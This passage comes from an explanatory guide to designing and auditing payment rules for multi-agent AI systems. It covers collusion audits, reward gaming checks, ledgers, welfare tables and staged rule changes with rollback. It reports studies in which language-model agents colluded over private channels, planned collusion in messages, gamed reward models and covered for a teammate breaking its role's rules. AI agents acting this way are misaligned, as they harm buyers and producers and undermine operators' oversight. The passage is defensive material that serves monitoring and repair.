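or $\lambda \ge 3/7$. A single choice could be a mistake, so the auditor needs many.

Nakamura and colleagues used tasks, such as allocating software jobs or hospital transfers, in which the agents exchange messages and then each choose their actions once. Because the agents choose only once, an auditor can calculate what would have happened if some of them had acted differently, without rerunning the task. The researchers measured how far the result fell short of what the agents could have achieved by cooperating, and had another language model look for collusion in the messages.

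In one experiment, researchers gave two agents a private channel without telling them to pursue any other goal. Most of the nineteen models tested showed some tendency to collude. This finding deserves some caution, because the researchers' example of an unprompted private message is fairly innocent. In it, one agent claims a high-priority job and suggests that the two avoid duplicating work. The private channel was also an artificial probe, and many deployed systems may not have one.

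Some agents planned in their messages to collude but then often chose actions that did no harm, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". An auditor should check both messages and actions, because reading only the messages would overstate the damage in such cases and looking only at the actions would miss the attempt. The auditor should also repeat the task without the private channel to separate collusion from ordinary mistakes.

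### Checks while the rule is in use

Once agents are paid, the designer needs at least one measure of results that doesn't affect anyone's pay. In the question-answering service, an expert could grade a random sample of answers without showing the grades to the agents or using them to choose which agents to keep. If accuracy is about 80%, a sample of 100 answers measures it to within about 8 percentage points, and 400 answers to within about 4, so small samples will miss a gradual decline.

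*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports a test of this kind on language models. One *reward model*, a program trained to predict people's preferences, guided what a language model wrote, and a different one scored the result. The gain appeared to be smaller when the two reward models disagreed more. A small gain on the independent measure may therefore reflect a difference in what the two models reward instead of gaming, so the designer should find out how often the measures disagree before the rule takes effect. Agreement between them doesn't rule out gaming, because both measures may miss the same fault.

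A ledger shows whether a rule creates or destroys money. In the market that Qi and colleagues built, money enters as rewards and as the starting wealth of new agents. It leaves as rent and as payments to the house, the operator's account, which receives the first winning bid on each task. Payments between agents cancel out. For any period, the total that agents hold should therefore change by

$$\text{rewards} + \text{starting wealth} - \text{rent} - \text{payments to the house}.$$

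Suppose the agents start the week with 1,000 cents. They receive 400 in rewards, newcomers bring 50, and the agents pay 100 in rent and 150 to the house. They should finish with 1,200. If their accounts hold 1,230, a rule may be paying sellers more than buyers pay. Or the operator may have deleted a bankrupt agent that owed the system 30 cents, which raises the total by cancelling the debt.

A designer who also pays incentives needs to watch the operator's account. Mguni and colleagues call a scheme *weakly budget balanced* if the agents receive no net payment from the designer. But agents can cheat even when the ledger balances. For example, two roasters can buy coffee from each other at the same inflated price without changing the total.

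Comparing profit with consumer surplus shows who gains. Suppose a service sells 100 jobs a week and its producers' profit rises from 100 cents. The table lists three possible reasons.

| Situation | Worth, price and cost per job | Producers' profit | Consumer surplus | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10, 7, 6 | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Cheaper production | 10, 7, 5 | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Higher price | 10, 9, 6 | 300 | 100 | 400 |
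| Poorer work at the old price | 6, 7, 3 | 400 | −100 | 300 |

Profit rises most in the case that is worst for consumers. The designer needs an independent estimate of what each job is worth, because buyers who can't judge quality may still value the poorer work at 10. These figures also leave out any harm to people outside the transaction.

A designer can estimate what an agent contributes by temporarily removing it, but the estimate can be misleading when the other agents adjust. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a system in which several agents each examine one region of an image and another combines their findings. It tried rewarding each regional agent by the difference its output made to the final report, and the results were slightly worse than with a shared reward. One reason it gives is that the combining agent could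 partly make up for a missing finding. Each regional agent's reward therefore also depended on how well the combining agent handled an unfamiliar gap in its input.

If two search agents can replace each other, both will appear useless when the designer removes them one at a time, so some tests should remove both. When agents can make up for each other's failures, a shared reward can also hide poor work. *GeoDisaster* (2026) points out that an agent that breaks the rules of its role still gets a full reward if others repair the damage. Its remedy is to check each agent's work at every step against the requirements of its role, and to compare the agent's score only with others for the same role.

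The designer can test for high prices by letting in a new competitor. If producers with costs of 6 cents have been charging 10, and a newcomer offers the same work for 7, the price should fall. If it doesn't, buyers may not have looked at the newcomer's offer, or the newcomer may have raised its price to match the others. In one of the simulated markets described earlier, prices were further above the competitive level with three patient sellers than with two. The operator can avoid these problems by running the newcomer itself, setting its price, and showing its offer to every buyer. Prices may rise again when the newcomer leaves, so the test has to continue for a while afterwards.

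### From signs to repairs

Most of these signs have several possible causes. The table gives the most likely fault for each, and the designer should confirm it with a second check before changing anything.

| Sign | Likely fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| G is high, but expert grades are low | G leaves out something that people want | change G before changing any payment |
| An agent's pay rises when G falls | the reward isn't factored | use a difference reward, or charge for the harm |
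| Some training runs end well and others badly | the rule has a good and a bad equilibrium | start from good behaviour, or add promises that remove the bad equilibrium |
| The team's score rises while one agent breaks its role's rules | other agents are covering for it | check each agent's work at each step |
| Agents hold more money than the ledger predicts | sellers receive more than buyers pay, or debts go unpaid | make the two sides of each sale equal, and require deposits |
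| Profit rises, surplus falls and welfare stays the same | weak competition | use sealed quotes and bring in a low-priced competitor |
| Profit rises and the quality of work falls | buyers can't judge quality | inspect samples, backed by bonds or reputation |
| Early producers in a chain leave while a later one profits | there is only one buyer for unfinished work | add a second buyer, or have the operator bid |
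| Private messages contain plans that the agents don't carry out | attempted collusion | remove the private channel and keep checking actions |

An agent that starts performing badly may have changed its behaviour, or may always have been unsuitable. Rauba and colleagues argue that the first case calls for monitoring and the second for screening. A designer can compare the agent's early and recent work on similar jobs to see which is more likely.

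### Changing a rule while agents learn under it

Suppose the question-answering service replaces the search agent's flat fee with a bonus for good answers. It should leave the writing agent's pay and the grading method unchanged for now. If it also changed the grading method in the same week, nobody could tell whether better grades came from better searches. Some measures only work together, such as a bond and the inspections that determine when an agent forfeits it, and the designer should treat these as a single change.

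The service should first try the bonus on a copy of the system. This avoids costly experiments on real users, but Wolpert and Tumer warn that when agents are trained in a simulation of the whole system, the result depends heavily on getting the details right. A trial can therefore rule out a bad change but can't prove that a change is safe.

The service should run the copy both with frozen agents and with agents that keep learning. Qi and colleagues evaluate their market by freezing the agents and their bids and turning off all payments, so that a test doesn't change what it measures. With frozen agents, the service can check that it calculates the bonus correctly and see what the bonus would cost at current quality. But frozen agents can't respond to the bonus, so the service also needs the run in which they keep learning, along with an exploiter trained to collect bonuses for poor searches.

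If both runs go well, the service can introduce the bonus for a small group of agents. Applying the bonus to randomly selected jobs for every agent would be risky, because agents that can tell which jobs pay more may work harder on those and neglect the rest. The trial would then make the bonus look better than it is.

The trial has to last long enough for the agents to adapt. In one of the pricing experiments described earlier, an agent kept its price high for about 200 rounds before lowering it in response to a cheaper competitor, so a 100-round trial would have missed the change. The service can use the run on the copy to estimate how long behaviour takes to settle, then allow extra time in the live system.

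Before the trial starts, the service should write down the conditions for restoring the old rule. For example, it might go back if graded accuracy falls by more than 5 percentage points in two samples of 400 answers in a row, or if bonuses cost more than 4 cents per answer. Without a written condition, people committed to the new rule may keep finding reasons to give it another week. If the agents start to harm someone, the service shouldn't wait for the adaptation period to end before restoring the old rule.

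Restoring the old payments may not restore the old behaviour. Agents could keep behaving as they learned to under the bad rule, just as agents in the stag hunt kept cooperating after researchers switched off the planner. Before the change, the service should save a copy of each agent it trains, so that it can restore both the agents and the payments. It can't restore agents that belong to other people, which is a reason to try the change on a smaller group of those agents first.

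Finally, one named person needs the authority to stop payments without waiting for a meeting or for the agents' owners to agree. That person's income shouldn't depend on how much the agents earn. Money may be impossible to recover once an agent has withdrawn it, so the service can hold each payment for a few days first. Honest producers depend on this money too, and in a chain they may leave if it stops. The rule should therefore state in advance that the service will still pay for work that passes inspection while other payments are on hold.
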